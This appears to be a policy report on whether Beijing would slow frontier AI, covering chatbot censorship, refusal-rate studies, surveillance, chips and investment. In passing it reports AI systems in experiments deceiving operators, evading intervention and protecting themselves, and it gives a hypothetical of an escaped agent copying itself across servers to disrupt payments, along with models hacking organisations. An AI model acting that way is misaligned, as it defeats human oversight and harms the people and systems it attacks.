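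ByteDance and Alibaba reacted before the rules took effect, announcing in early July that they would close the customised agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps, according to ABC Color's *China endurece la regulación de servicios de IA* (2026). Xinhua adds Tencent's Yuanbao to the list. These agents were mostly chatbots whose tasks and conversational style users could adjust, so their closure is weak evidence that Beijing wants to restrict AI agents in general. The rules exempt customer service, work assistants, education and scientific research, all uses that AI Plus is meant to spread, provided they don't involve continuing emotional interaction.

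### What censorship costs

Refusals are the most directly measured effect of censorship. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* compares Chinese and foreign models on 145 politically sensitive prompts. When prompted in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60%, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The foreign models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers.

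All four Chinese companies work under the same law, yet one refused six times as often as another. This suggests that much of the loss comes from how a company chooses to comply, and that a cautious company refuses far more than it has to. The comparison includes GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which were several generations old by 2026, so the percentages may not hold for current chatbots. A model that rarely refuses may still be censored, because it may give the official line or change the subject. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, calls this "soft" censorship and calls refusal "hard" censorship.

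The same study describes earlier research which found that DeepSeek's R1 avoided political subjects in several languages, and that this avoidance carried over to smaller models trained on R1's output. At least part of the censorship must therefore be in the model itself, not only in DeepSeek's online filters.

Refusing to discuss Tiananmen makes a model less useful, but it doesn't make it worse at mathematics or programming, which the refusal studies don't test. Any loss of capability would more likely come from limits on training data. Suppose a website has a million pages and 6% of them contain forbidden material. The national standard bars a company from using any of the site, so the company loses 940,000 acceptable pages along with the 60,000 forbidden ones. This rule probably affects news sites and discussion forums most. Collections of code and scientific papers contain far less political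 material, and they matter more for the abilities that companies compete on.

Censorship did not keep the Chinese company DeepSeek from getting close to the frontier with R1. DeepSeek released the model while the 2023 measures were in force, and the Carnegie Endowment considered it comparable in performance to the most advanced American models. But R1 came out before the national standard took effect, and nobody knows how good it would have been without political filtering.

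To comply, companies also need staff and time to update the keywords and test questions, check the training data, and review every item of data used to teach the model safe behaviour. This is easier for Alibaba, which can spread the cost over a huge business, than for a start-up. The work might delay a small company's chatbot, but its cost depends on rules about content and would hardly change if the company trained a much larger model.

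### Why censors might want a slower frontier

More capable models could make all of these controls less effective. A list of test questions covers much of what might go wrong with a weak chatbot, which repeats what it has learned. A stronger one can translate a foreign article, play a dissident historian or reason from permitted facts to a forbidden conclusion. This gives users more ways to get answers the assessors never thought to test, and 1,000 sampled questions cover a smaller share of what the model can do.

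AI agents add to the difficulty of controlling information. Filtering the training data of an agent that can browse the web does not stop it from bringing back other material. An agent can also act, for example by sending messages or writing software that gets around internet blocks. The tests in the national standard assess a model's written output and would have to change a great deal to cover these actions.

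Open-weight models are the hardest to control. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer's online filters no longer apply and the developer can't recall the model. The model keeps the behavior it learned in training, as the research on R1 found, but people with enough skill can train that behavior away. The refusal study included one such retrained model, Llama2-uncensored, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 that a developer had altered to refuse less. The national standard requires models that run on a phone or computer to have a security module and to receive new banned keywords whenever the device goes online. That works for a product the company still manages, but not for weights that a user has copied and altered.

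Slower progress would give regulators time to deal with these problems. The national standard took effect three years after ChatGPT's release, although the standards body had issued technical guidance in early 2024. Models changed a great deal in that time. If they had changed less, the tests would have fitted them better.

The problems with agents and open weights, however, come from how models are used and released. Censors could solve them while training continued, by banning agents from browsing foreign sites or forbidding companies to publish weights inside China. Only the worry that more capable models could better evade tests is a reason to limit capability itself, and greater capability could also help the censors. A stronger model may be better at recognising disguised questions and at distinguishing the history questions it must answer from those it must refuse.

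### Why the Party can probably do without one

The 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory can therefore train a model and use it in its own research, and a steelmaker can use one in its mills, without putting it through the political tests. This exemption would make little sense if officials thought that a powerful model was a political danger even when the public couldn't reach it.

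Regulators could change their minds about covering only services for the public, since they set that limit when Chinese models were weaker. But the companion rules of 2026 have the same limit, even though China's leaders had become much more confident about the country's AI by then. As the Carnegie Endowment's pattern would predict, Beijing has tightened control of what AI tells people, but it has so far left the training of stronger models alone.

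The Party has also previously dealt with an information technology that seemed to threaten its control. In the 2010s, apps such as Douyin and Jinri Toutiao began to choose news and videos for each user, which could push officially approved stories out of sight. The CAC's 2022 rules required companies to register their algorithms, promote "positive energy" and let users turn off personalized recommendations. The Carnegie Endowment notes that parts of these rules were too vague to enforce. Hundreds of millions of people kept using the apps, and the registration system became the model for the one that chatbots now go through. Beijing also shielded its wider internet market from most large Western competitors and let Chinese companies grow there.

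That barrier gives censors a reason to want good Chinese models. The 2023 measures allow the CAC to have foreign AI services blocked if they break Chinese rules. Some people get around such blocks, and they have more reason to when the domestic product is much worse. Wang reports that censors have removed articles urging the government to allow foreign AI tools and asking whether China is becoming an "AI island". If China slowed down alone and its models fell far behind American ones, demand for uncensored foreign chatbots would probably grow, which could weaken the Party's control of information. This objection would not apply to a mutual slowdown, which would also hold back foreign models.

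AI also reduces the labor that censorship requires. Wang says it can help platforms detect coded language, spot posts before they go viral and tailor propaganda to different audiences. She offers no measurements, so it is hard to know how much censors have gained so far. But censorship once needed large numbers of people to read posts, which language models do very quickly, so weaker models would make the censors' job harder.

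Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese technology law, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that Beijing controls information strictly but otherwise regulates the AI industry leniently, because the Party draws its legitimacy from growth and nationalism as well as from stability. The government also invests in AI companies, supplies them and buys from them, which weakens its commitment to regulating them. American chip controls and the damage from the technology crackdown of 2020 to 2022 weakened that commitment further.

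Zhang wrote before DeepSeek's R1, when China's economy was weak and the country was plainly behind in AI. The economy is still weak, but China's leaders have grown more confident, so her account has been partly tested, and it has held up well. Beijing has since introduced the national standard, the labelling rules and the companion rules, all of which deal with content or services to the public, and it has continued to finance AI companies.

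She thinks this could change, because the government has been lenient partly because AI's harms do not yet immediately threaten social and political stability. She also warns that top officials may recognise a serious harm too late to reverse it. If a Chinese model helped spread a protest across several cities, for example, Beijing would probably impose much harsher rules. It would have many options short of limiting training, such as suspending the service, which the 2023 measures already allow.

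### Training, release or public services?

Beijing's desire to control information gives it a strong reason to restrict public AI services, and it has done so repeatedly since 2023. The same motive affects releases, since companies must test a chatbot before they launch it. Censors would also have good grounds for blocking the publication of powerful open-weight models in China. The export licences that Beijing proposed in October 2026 wouldn't prevent publication there, because they would keep the weights from foreigners but let Chinese users download them.

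The desire to control information affects only the content of training, meaning which texts go into a model and which answers it learns to avoid. A company can satisfy officials on both while using as many chips as it can get. Officials would have a reason to limit capability if developers could no longer get the strongest models to pass the political tests, whatever they tried. Even then, the CAC could refuse to register the chatbot without stopping the company from using the model in its own research.

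## Could advanced AI weaken the Party's hold on power?

The Party could lose power because of AI even if it censored every public chatbot in China. A private company might use AI to become too powerful to discipline. A Chinese laboratory might build a system that nobody can control, or an American system might escape its developers and cause chaos in China. Of these risks, only the fear of an uncontrollable Chinese system would give Beijing a strong reason to stop its own laboratories, and Chinese leaders have shown little sign that they expect to lose control of one.

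### Companies that become too powerful

The Party lets private companies grow rich as long as none of them can defy it. If one company's AI ran payments, hospital records and the paperwork of most city governments, officials would struggle to punish the company without disrupting daily life, and its managers might know more about the public than the ministries do. Frontier AI makes such dependence more likely because few companies can afford to train it. A government worried about this might hold such companies back before they become indispensable.

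Beijing did something similar between 2020 and 2022. In November 2020 regulators made a last-minute decision to halt the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company linked to Alibaba. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and that summer they opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi days after it sold shares in the United States. State bodies took board seats in some companies. The government also wrecked the for-profit tutoring industry, worth tens of billions of dollars. The Carnegie Endowment connects the crackdown to Xi's campaign against inequality and to a wish for political control around the Party's hundredth anniversary in 2021, so fear of powerful companies was only part of the motive.

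The fines were a small part of the crackdown's cost. Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value between early 2021 and late 2022, and by 2023 foreign investment in China had turned negative. Covid lockdowns, the property slump and the threat of removal from American stock exchanges also frightened investors, so the crackdown's exact share of these losses is unknown.

Beijing relaxed the campaign in late 2022, after ChatGPT and American chip controls had shaken its confidence in Chinese technology. Many local governments were also too deep in debt to pay salaries. In November and December people protested against the lockdowns and the worsening economy, some holding up blank sheets of paper. The government began requiring regulators to assess how new rules would affect the economy, especially business confidence. By early 2025 China's leaders were inviting AI entrepreneurs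 to high-level Party meetings.

The crackdown shows that the Party will accept large losses to bring companies into line, at least while the economy is strong. But it is a poor precedent for slowing AI, because officials didn't think they were giving up technological progress. According to Carnegie, many in the Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States, and that strict regulation might help by steering companies towards strategically valuable work. Regulators punished Ant, Alibaba and Didi for how they did business, not for building software that was too capable.

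Beijing also has ways to control a company without delaying its research. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly handed in their passports because they may know state secrets, and the authorities have told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. If officials came to fear DeepSeek itself, they could put someone on its board or take it over while its engineers kept training models. Publishing a model's weights also limits the developer's power, since customers can run the model without its permission.

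A new crackdown might still slow frontier AI by accident. Investors who remember Ant's halted share sale could refuse to fund start-ups, and founders could avoid ambitious projects. Beijing has already seen how expensive a crackdown can be, so it has a reason to choose narrower controls next time.

### A Chinese system that nobody controls

The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI, thinks that even without a treaty, Beijing would stop its own companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. He argues that nobody knows how to control such a system, so the Party would lose power to it if a Chinese company built one, and that the Party wants to keep power above all else. He applies the same reasoning to Washington. Once both governments had stopped AGI at home for selfish reasons, he expects they would cooperate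 to stop it everywhere else.

The argument depends on how certain Chinese leaders are that they would lose control. Suppose they think any AGI has a 20% chance of escaping and bringing down the Party, whichever country builds it, and that one system's escape doesn't affect the other's chances. The Party's risk of losing power would then depend on both countries' choices:

| | United States stops | United States builds |
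|---|---|---|
| **China stops** | 0% | 20% |
| **China builds** | 20% | 36% |

If the United States builds AGI anyway, China can reduce the risk of an accident from 36% to 20% by stopping. But that would leave an 80% chance that the American system works as intended and China has nothing to match it. Chinese leaders would build AGI too if they feared American power more than an accident.

If they were certain that any AGI would escape, every figure in the table except the 0% would become 100%. China would then have nothing to lose by stopping, as Tegmark argues, but stopping would make the Party safer only if the United States stopped too. He expects that it would, because American leaders don't want to lose power either.

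Neither government has behaved as Tegmark predicts. He says leaders in both countries don't yet understand the stakes because companies have persuaded them that developers will solve the control problem in time if they move quickly. He compares this to the campaigns that once defended tobacco and asbestos. His explanation could be true, but it makes his claim hard to test, because if Beijing doesn't forbid AGI, he can say its leaders are misinformed.

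Some people close to the Chinese government accept part of his premise. In August 2026 Xue Lan, a policy scholar, and Chen Ying wrote in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, that AI systems in experiments had deceived their operators, avoided intervention and tried to protect themselves. Their *以丰富国际公共产品供给引领人工智能全球治理* (2026) warns of serious and unpredictable consequences if a system's goals depart from human intentions and people can't intervene in time.

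Yet they don't conclude that anyone should stop developing advanced AI. They recommend flexible regulation, including trial schemes in which companies test products under supervision, and they celebrate the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Tegmark might say they have noticed the danger but not accepted what it implies. They might answer that a risk seen mainly in simulated tests is a reason to improve safeguards, not to give up the technology.

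Weng Chunlu is a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains Party officials. Weng's *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) examines how China can avoid an AI "Chernobyl accident". The comparison has political implications because the 1986 nuclear disaster also discredited the Soviet authorities. Weng recommends safety thresholds, backup systems and planning for the worst case. Officials could set a safety threshold that limits training, but one doctoral researcher's proposal is weak evidence that they will.

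The Party's firm control over Chinese companies may also make it overconfident. It can tell DeepSeek's managers what to do, and they will probably obey. But if Tegmark is right, the managers might be unable to control the system, and a seat on the board would not give the Party control of it either.

### An American system that escapes

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, published in September 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests that Chinese leaders probably worry more about American laboratories than about their own. Like Tegmark, it starts from the Party's wish to keep power, which an uncontrolled AI could threaten by causing chaos across China. The Party believes it "has a handle on" Chinese laboratories, the Center argues, but it has no such control over an American company that rushes out a new model under pressure from competitors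 and investors.

The fear became more credible in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their internal models had hacked other organisations. A similar system could one day hack Chinese banks or power stations, even if no one told it to.

If this is what worries Beijing, it has a reason to want the United States to slow down, but not to slow its own AI development. Suppose an American AI agent copies itself onto servers around the world and starts disrupting payments in Shanghai. The agent would have escaped whether or not DeepSeek had paused its training the year before. A pause might have made the damage worse, because China's defenders would have had weaker models for finding and repairing the flaws the agent was using. Beijing would have a reason to accept limits on Chinese AI only if Washington demanded them in return for limits on American AI.

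The Center has little evidence of what Chinese leaders think. It says the Party "likely" sees things this way and cites Xi's call in July for AI to remain under human control, but Xi didn't specify whose AI he meant. The Center's interpretation is plausible, and it suits the think tank's aim of getting Washington to discuss the speed of AI development with Beijing.

### What the security minister wrote

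Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, published the most detailed official account of these dangers on 13 September 2026. His ministry runs China's foreign intelligence and secret police, and his article appeared in the CAC's magazine. He named six risks, which the Chinese finance site 金融界 reprinted in *人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026):

- "Hostile forces" could use fake videos, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and in bulk, which would directly threaten China's political system and ideology.
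- AI could make cyberattacks easier and cheaper. Chen's examples are Claude Mythos, made by Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
- Foreign spies could use AI to gather secrets, while careless Chinese users give sensitive material to foreign AI products.
- Countries with an advantage in AI could use export controls, industry standards and closed models to hold others back.
- AI could develop faster than the law, leaving officials unsure who is responsible for an automated decision.
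- AI could change warfare, as Chen thinks it already has in the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel.

Chen puts political security first and blames people for the threat to it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), gives the example of a fake video in which Xi appears to make an announcement. Many people might act on it before the authorities could deny it. Existing software can produce such a video, and someone abroad could make it with a foreign model, so China would gain almost no protection by training its next model more slowly.

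Chen's six risks do not include a Chinese system escaping its operators. He comes closest when he criticizes OpenClaw and similar open-source agents for two ordinary security flaws. He says that outsiders could take over the agents' permissions on a user's device and that the agents could leak private information.

Chen fears the American models in his list as weapons, so their inclusion doesn't support the Center's theory. He worries that some countries and organisations can now find software flaws in bulk and link them into an attack automatically. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

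His remedies would expand China's AI industry. He begins with the Party's leadership, including its control of the internet and data, 聯合新聞網 reports. He also wants a platform for monitoring AI risks and regular guidance for companies and government departments. But he also asks for more research on AI chips and development software, shared pools of data and a national computing network, according to 联合早报. Companies need these to train stronger models, so he does not seem to want that training slowed.

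The article's opening supports the same reading. Chen calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement", in Cowhig's English version (2026), *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea* (Dima, 2026) reports Chan's view that the warning is part of a case for Beijing to move faster in using AI to find weaknesses and defend against new kinds of attackers.

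News reports disagree about whether Chen was also responding to Amodei's call for a slower pace, made public a day earlier. The Insider, citing The Washington Post, says he directly linked the proposal to American chip controls. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) says he never mentioned the proposal and finds no sign that anyone coordinated the timing.

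Bloomberg's account fits the Chinese text better. The Insider's quotation joins two sentences that Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) prints separately, one from Chen's fourth risk, about export controls, and one from his opening paragraph. Neither mentions a slowdown. A minister's article for an official magazine also probably takes longer than a day to write and approve. Chen's article is therefore good evidence of what his ministry worries about, but not of how Beijing would respond to a proposal to slow down.

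### AI as an instrument of rule

AI also helps the Party stay in power, and the Party was quick to adopt it. Between 2017 and early 2020 the government widely installed surveillance systems that use AI to recognise faces and voices. By the time of the crackdown, the Chinese companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk dominated the world market for facial recognition, and Hikvision was a leader in surveillance cameras. According to Cowhig's summary, the AI Plus programme now includes policing, public safety, city management and internet supervision.

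Such tools could make protest harder to organise. A police force that can identify most of the faces in a crowd needs fewer officers and can find the organisers sooner. Software can also help with routine government work, such as sorting complaints or checking permits, and the Party may become more popular if services improve as a result. 赵, an independent commentator, expects rulers facing a crisis of public trust to use technology both to keep order and to present "modern" administration as a new reason to accept their rule. He concludes that China is bound to bet on AI, though he argues from general incentives rather than evidence about particular decisions.

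Chinese academics describe AI's political benefits and dangers together. Chen Dong-dong, in *Algorithm Embedded in Political Security Governance*, treats algorithms as a new carrier of power that is now part of all political security work. Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan, in *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理*, say that AI can help officials identify public needs and measure how well policies work. They also warn that it could draw some users away from the official ideology and weaken public support for the political system. They recommend using AI to strengthen political security while having people monitor more closely what recommendation algorithms promote, and they don't suggest that the Party use less AI.

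The benefits to the Party are a strong reason to keep deploying AI but a weaker reason to train the most capable models. Before ChatGPT appeared, Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition but were well behind in language models. Much of the surveillance state was therefore built with narrow tools, such as software that matches a face to an identity card. Officials have since used DeepSeek's models to help search for missing people, and the police could keep using those models even if all further training stopped.

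More capable models might still help with harder work. An AI agent could read millions of private messages for signs of a planned strike, or combine travel, payment and camera records to work out who is organising it. The available studies of Chinese surveillance don't measure how much better a frontier model would do this than one a year or two older, so any estimate would be a guess. Even a modest model can flag suspicious messages for a human officer to read.

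Cyber defence and war differ from domestic surveillance because the opponent is also improving. A camera system doesn't get worse at recognising faces when an American company trains a stronger model, but a bank's defences might fail if attackers can find flaws that its own software misses. Foreign rivals are therefore the Party's main security reason to pursue frontier AI, since it could police its own population with much weaker systems.

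### Which of these fears depend on existential risk?

The fear of powerful companies is separate from existential risk, since Ant worried regulators without having any advanced AI. Chen's fears are also separate from it, because they are about people using AI to spread rumours, steal secrets or attack networks.

The Center's argument uses the idea that an AI system could escape its developers, but the escape wouldn't have to be permanent to endanger the Party. A temporary breakdown inside China could be enough. The Center also describes loss of control as a potentially existential threat, but this report excludes existential risk, so that part of its case for talks doesn't count here.

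Tegmark's argument depends much more on existential risk. A system able to take power from a party with a large army and police force could probably take it from other governments too, so proof that AI could never permanently control humanity would remove most of his reason for Beijing to stop. A Chinese system might still bring down the Party before people regained control. Chinese leaders could fear that without believing AI could cause human extinction, but they would have to take loss of control at home far more seriously than Chen does in his six risks.

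## What does China gain from moving fast?

Beijing hopes AI will bring faster growth, independence from American technology, a stronger army and influence abroad. These are good reasons to put AI to use quickly, but weaker reasons to train the world's most capable models, because models a little behind the best could deliver much of the benefit. Chinese companies are spending heavily to reach the frontier anyway, and researchers disagree about whether the government is also racing to reach it.

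### Growth with fewer workers

For decades China's economy grew by moving people from farms into factories and by building homes. The working-age population has been shrinking for more than ten years. The property sector, roughly a third of GDP according to *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu 2025), is in a long slump.

If China's workforce shrinks by 1% a year and the government wants the economy to grow by 5%, output per worker must rise by about 6%. Software that drafts documents or spots faults on a production line could provide part of that rise. Ji Mo, the chief China economist at DBS Bank, has said that AI can "partially offset" problems such as an ageing population.

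A country can be short of farmhands and carers while its graduates can't find office jobs, so China can have a labour shortage alongside youth unemployment of 17%. The shrinking workforce will also matter more over decades than it does this year.

Beijing may also need growth more than its own figures suggest. Officially, the economy grew by 5.2% in the first three quarters of 2025. Rosen, Wright and colleagues (2025) doubt that figure in *China's Economy*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, and estimate that growth in 2024 was only about half that rate.

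Several Chinese economists doubt that AI will fill the gap. Wu Xiaoying of Peking University compares it to earlier computers, which companies bought in large numbers long before productivity statistics improved. Xu Chenggang of Stanford expects little effect unless Beijing also revives property and household spending. In his view, a furniture maker that cuts its costs with AI still can't sell more wardrobes if families aren't buying flats. If these economists are right, China gains less from speed than its leaders hope, but the government may push ahead anyway because it has few other sources of growth.

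### The AI Plus targets

Beijing's main plan for turning AI into growth is AI Plus. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council set three dates:

- By 2027, the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70%.
- By 2030, it should exceed 90%, and AI should be a major source of growth.
- By 2035, China should have fully entered an "intelligent" economy and society.

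The plan names six fields for AI, including industry, science and government, but its targets of 70% and then 90% apply to smart devices and agents. People often wrongly summarise them as the share of key sectors adopting AI. The plan's list of smart devices includes phones, cars, home appliances and watches, so officials could get a long way towards 70% by counting new phones with an AI assistant, which would do little for productivity.

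Most of the plan is about using AI, though it also supports stronger models. The State Council wants research into new model designs, more efficient training methods and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. A later manufacturing plan, translated by CSET, promotes three to five general-purpose models for use across the sector, with specialised models for each industry. This division makes sense because, according to the Carnegie Endowment, no province can afford to train its own frontier model, but each can adapt an open one to local needs at a fraction of the cost. A few strong models could then serve the whole country, so Beijing has some interest in their quality even if it mainly cares about using AI in factories.

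### Chips of its own

Xi complained in June 2024 that other countries controlled some of the key technologies China needs, according to The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024). US export controls have made this dependence most painful in chips. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, the state promises "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The state also commits to developing high-performance AI chips and the software that runs on them, according to AI News' *China's five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment* (2026).

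Rapid adoption helps here because chipmakers need customers. If Chinese hospitals and factories use more AI, cloud companies buy more chips, and Huawei and its competitors can use the income to develop better ones. Beijing is reportedly planning a network of data centres with at least 80% domestic chips, at a cost of 2 trillion yuan over five years. Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, points out that officials had announced that sum 18 months earlier, and that it comes to only about $60 billion a year.

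Relying on domestic chips can also slow the development of China's best models. Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres to train their most advanced models until Washington tightened its rules on this in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* cites a Reuters report that Tencent may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, which can't yet make enough chips. Moonshot AI warned that losing the overseas chips could stretch the time between its major models from six months to more than a year. Executives and analysts quoted in *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) say there is no guarantee that Chinese chips will catch up with Nvidia's.

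Alibaba, which is further along than most, is training the next version of its Qwen model on chips it designed itself, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*. Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects the pace of new models to become "more controllable" as this capacity grows. A company can plan further ahead if the US government can't cut off its chips, even if each chip is worse.

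### "Intelligentised" warfare

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), first mechanised and then linked their units through digital networks. The PLA calls the next stage "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI would help to find targets, steer drones and advise commanders. Chinese military analysts also use the term for the more ambitious aim of using AI to control the will of an enemy's top decision-makers. The Five-Year Plan makes the transition to intelligentised warfare a priority and emphasises unmanned and autonomous systems, according to the defence publisher Janes.

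AI appeals to the PLA partly because it might let China "leapfrog" a stronger opponent. In 2024, The Strategist thought Xi was hoping the army could go through several stages of modernisation at once instead of finishing each in turn, so that China could compete without first matching every American ship and aircraft. This account of Xi's hopes is poor evidence of what the PLA can do now.

Much military AI would not need a frontier model. A drone has to recognise a ship with whatever chip fits on board, and that chip can't run a model with trillions of parameters. Planning a campaign would probably benefit more from the strongest models, as cyber defence does, so being a year behind the United States could matter there.

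### Influence through free models

Chinese companies win users abroad partly by giving their models away. In its AI Plus plan, the State Council calls AI an international public good and promises to help countries in the Global South build their own AI capabilities. It also asks for open-source projects with international influence and encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to them.

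Free models can bring China influence indirectly. If a company in Nairobi builds medical software on Qwen, its engineers learn Alibaba's tools, and the company may rent Alibaba's cloud when it needs more computing power. Kenya's government may also feel some goodwill towards China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that these advantages were large enough to make Beijing unlikely to reduce its support for open-source AI. The export-licence draft of October 2026 partly contradicts this prediction, because it would restrict exports of the strongest models' weights, which suggests Beijing is willing to give up some influence to protect its technology.

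There is good evidence that people use Chinese models, but much less that this use brings China influence. Global Times quotes figures from the American data company Databricks, according to which Z.ai's GLM models accounted for more than 60% of use among open-weight models in early November 2026. That share excludes closed models such as OpenAI's, and it comes from one company's data as reported by a state newspaper. It also doesn't show that any GLM users have become friendlier to Beijing.

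Chinese companies can keep these users with models that are near the frontier but not at it. A developer who wants a free model will choose the best free one, even if a closed American model is better. If American companies gave away models as good as their closed ones, Chinese companies would have to catch up or lose many of these users.

### Provincial competition and the warnings about waste

Provincial officials also speed up AI development, often to attract investment and show their superiors that they are competent administrators. An AI park is easier to show off than well-run public services such as sewage. Liaoning, a north-eastern province known for heavy industry, responded to AI Plus by setting a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. The Party secretary of Guangxi, a southern region with little AI industry, said the region "cannot be absent" from the sector.

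Chinese provinces subsidised the same industries, including solar panels and electric cars, until factories were making more than they could sell. Pan Helin, who advises the industry ministry, warned that tax breaks and direct investment could create similar overcapacity in AI. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences expected "a tangle of bad debts". In July 2025 Xi asked officials whether every province ought to be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. By November 2026 an official Party publication was warning about data centres without enough demand, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026).

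These warnings are a reason to build fewer duplicate projects, but not much of a reason to slow frontier AI, and acting on them might speed it up. Suppose ten provinces each buy 10,000 chips for half-empty data centres. No company can easily train one large model across ten scattered sites. If Beijing made the provinces pool their money, one company could have 100,000 chips in one place and train a stronger model at the same total cost. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, made a similar complaint about companies in 2023. He called the repeated development of basic models a "tremendous waste of social resources" and wanted developers to build many applications on a few large models.

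Some commentators think China spends too little on AI. Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) argues that companies capture only a small part of the value their models create, so they invest less than would benefit the economy. By that argument, the state should subsidise AI more.

The danger of a financial crash is a better reason for restraint. Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) have fallen to about a tenth of their peak, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. If a wave of failures threatened savers and local budgets, Beijing might curb lending for data centres, leaving companies less to spend on training. The resulting slowdown in frontier AI would be a side effect, and would probably last only until the finances recovered.

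### The case that China is not racing

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks Beijing has accepted second place in AI models for now. He calls its strategy "fast follow" in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. In his account, China aims to catch up in chips over about ten years while keeping its models within a year or two of American ones, partly by smuggling chips and stealing technology. It also aims to put those models into factories, robots and weapons faster than Americans do.

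Alexander infers that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or in AI that improves itself. If they did, he argues, they would be terrified of a two-year lag, because American systems might gain a permanent lead in that time. He bases much of this on private conversations, and he makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reach a similar conclusion from what Beijing has published. They found that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, that most influential policy advisers doubted it was close, and that China was not organising a state project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb. Their latest evidence dates from the summer of 2025. Since then, the draft Five-Year Plan has included a promise to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", according to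 Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). This is a modest commitment, and Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

The Chinese state backs a programme in Beijing to develop AGI, but its director, Song-Chun Zhu, complains that large models have drawn attention away from basic research. The government could therefore want AGI eventually without wanting ever larger versions of today's models.

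Alexander's expectation that China will win on applications looks doubtful. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate the United States and its allies dominant in digital applications and services, and China dominant in connected devices, such as cars and robots. This is compatible with Alexander's statement that China's advantage is mainly in hardware, but a bet on hardware alone is narrower than a bet on applications in general. Goujon and colleagues also consider the two sides level in models, which suggests that Chinese companies have not been neglecting models.

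### The case that it is

Alibaba has stated the boldest aim. In September 2025 Wu Yongming announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence. The company was already committed to investing 380 billion yuan, then worth over $53 billion, over three years, under a programme that it had announced that February, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. In November 2026 an executive at its cloud business said that the company's AI investment over the next five years would far exceed that sum, HK01's *阿里雲估AI開支將超3800億 擴展在港數據中心* (2026) reports. That promise should be easy to keep, since Alibaba's capital spending came to 118 billion yuan in just two quarters of 2026. Figures in Huxiu's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026) and from City News Service show how hard Alibaba and Tencent are pushing:

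| Billion yuan, 2026 | Capital spending, April–June | Free cash flow, April–June | Capital spending, July–September | Free cash flow, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 67.7 | −44.7 | 50.5 | −34.5 |
| Tencent | 52.8 | −13.8 | 81.4 | −69.0 |

Both companies spent far more than they brought in, as measured by free cash flow, the money a company has left after running its business and paying for investments. Tencent invested more between July and September than in all of 2025. The commentator in Huxiu estimates that at least 80% of the April to June spending went on AI, and believes that whichever company stops first will fall behind.

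The start-ups are raising money too. DeepSeek had long avoided outside investors, but in May 2026 it began sounding them out, according to Global Neighbours' *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти залучають понад $50 млрд на розвиток ШІ* (2026) reports that by October it was seeking at least $11.9 billion. Huxiu writes that DeepSeek's first step after raising funds was to build a large data centre. Moonshot had already released the huge Kimi K3, which suggests it isn't content with small, cheap models.

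Spending on data centres doesn't prove that a company is racing to superintelligence, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Alibaba attributes its spending to customer demand, and its AI products earned almost 18 billion yuan between July and September. The models that Baidu and Tencent released in November 2026 were small and cheap to run. Z.ai made its GLM-5.3 better at programming by training an existing model further instead of building a larger one. All of this is what we would expect if China were betting on applications, but a shortage of chips might also explain it.

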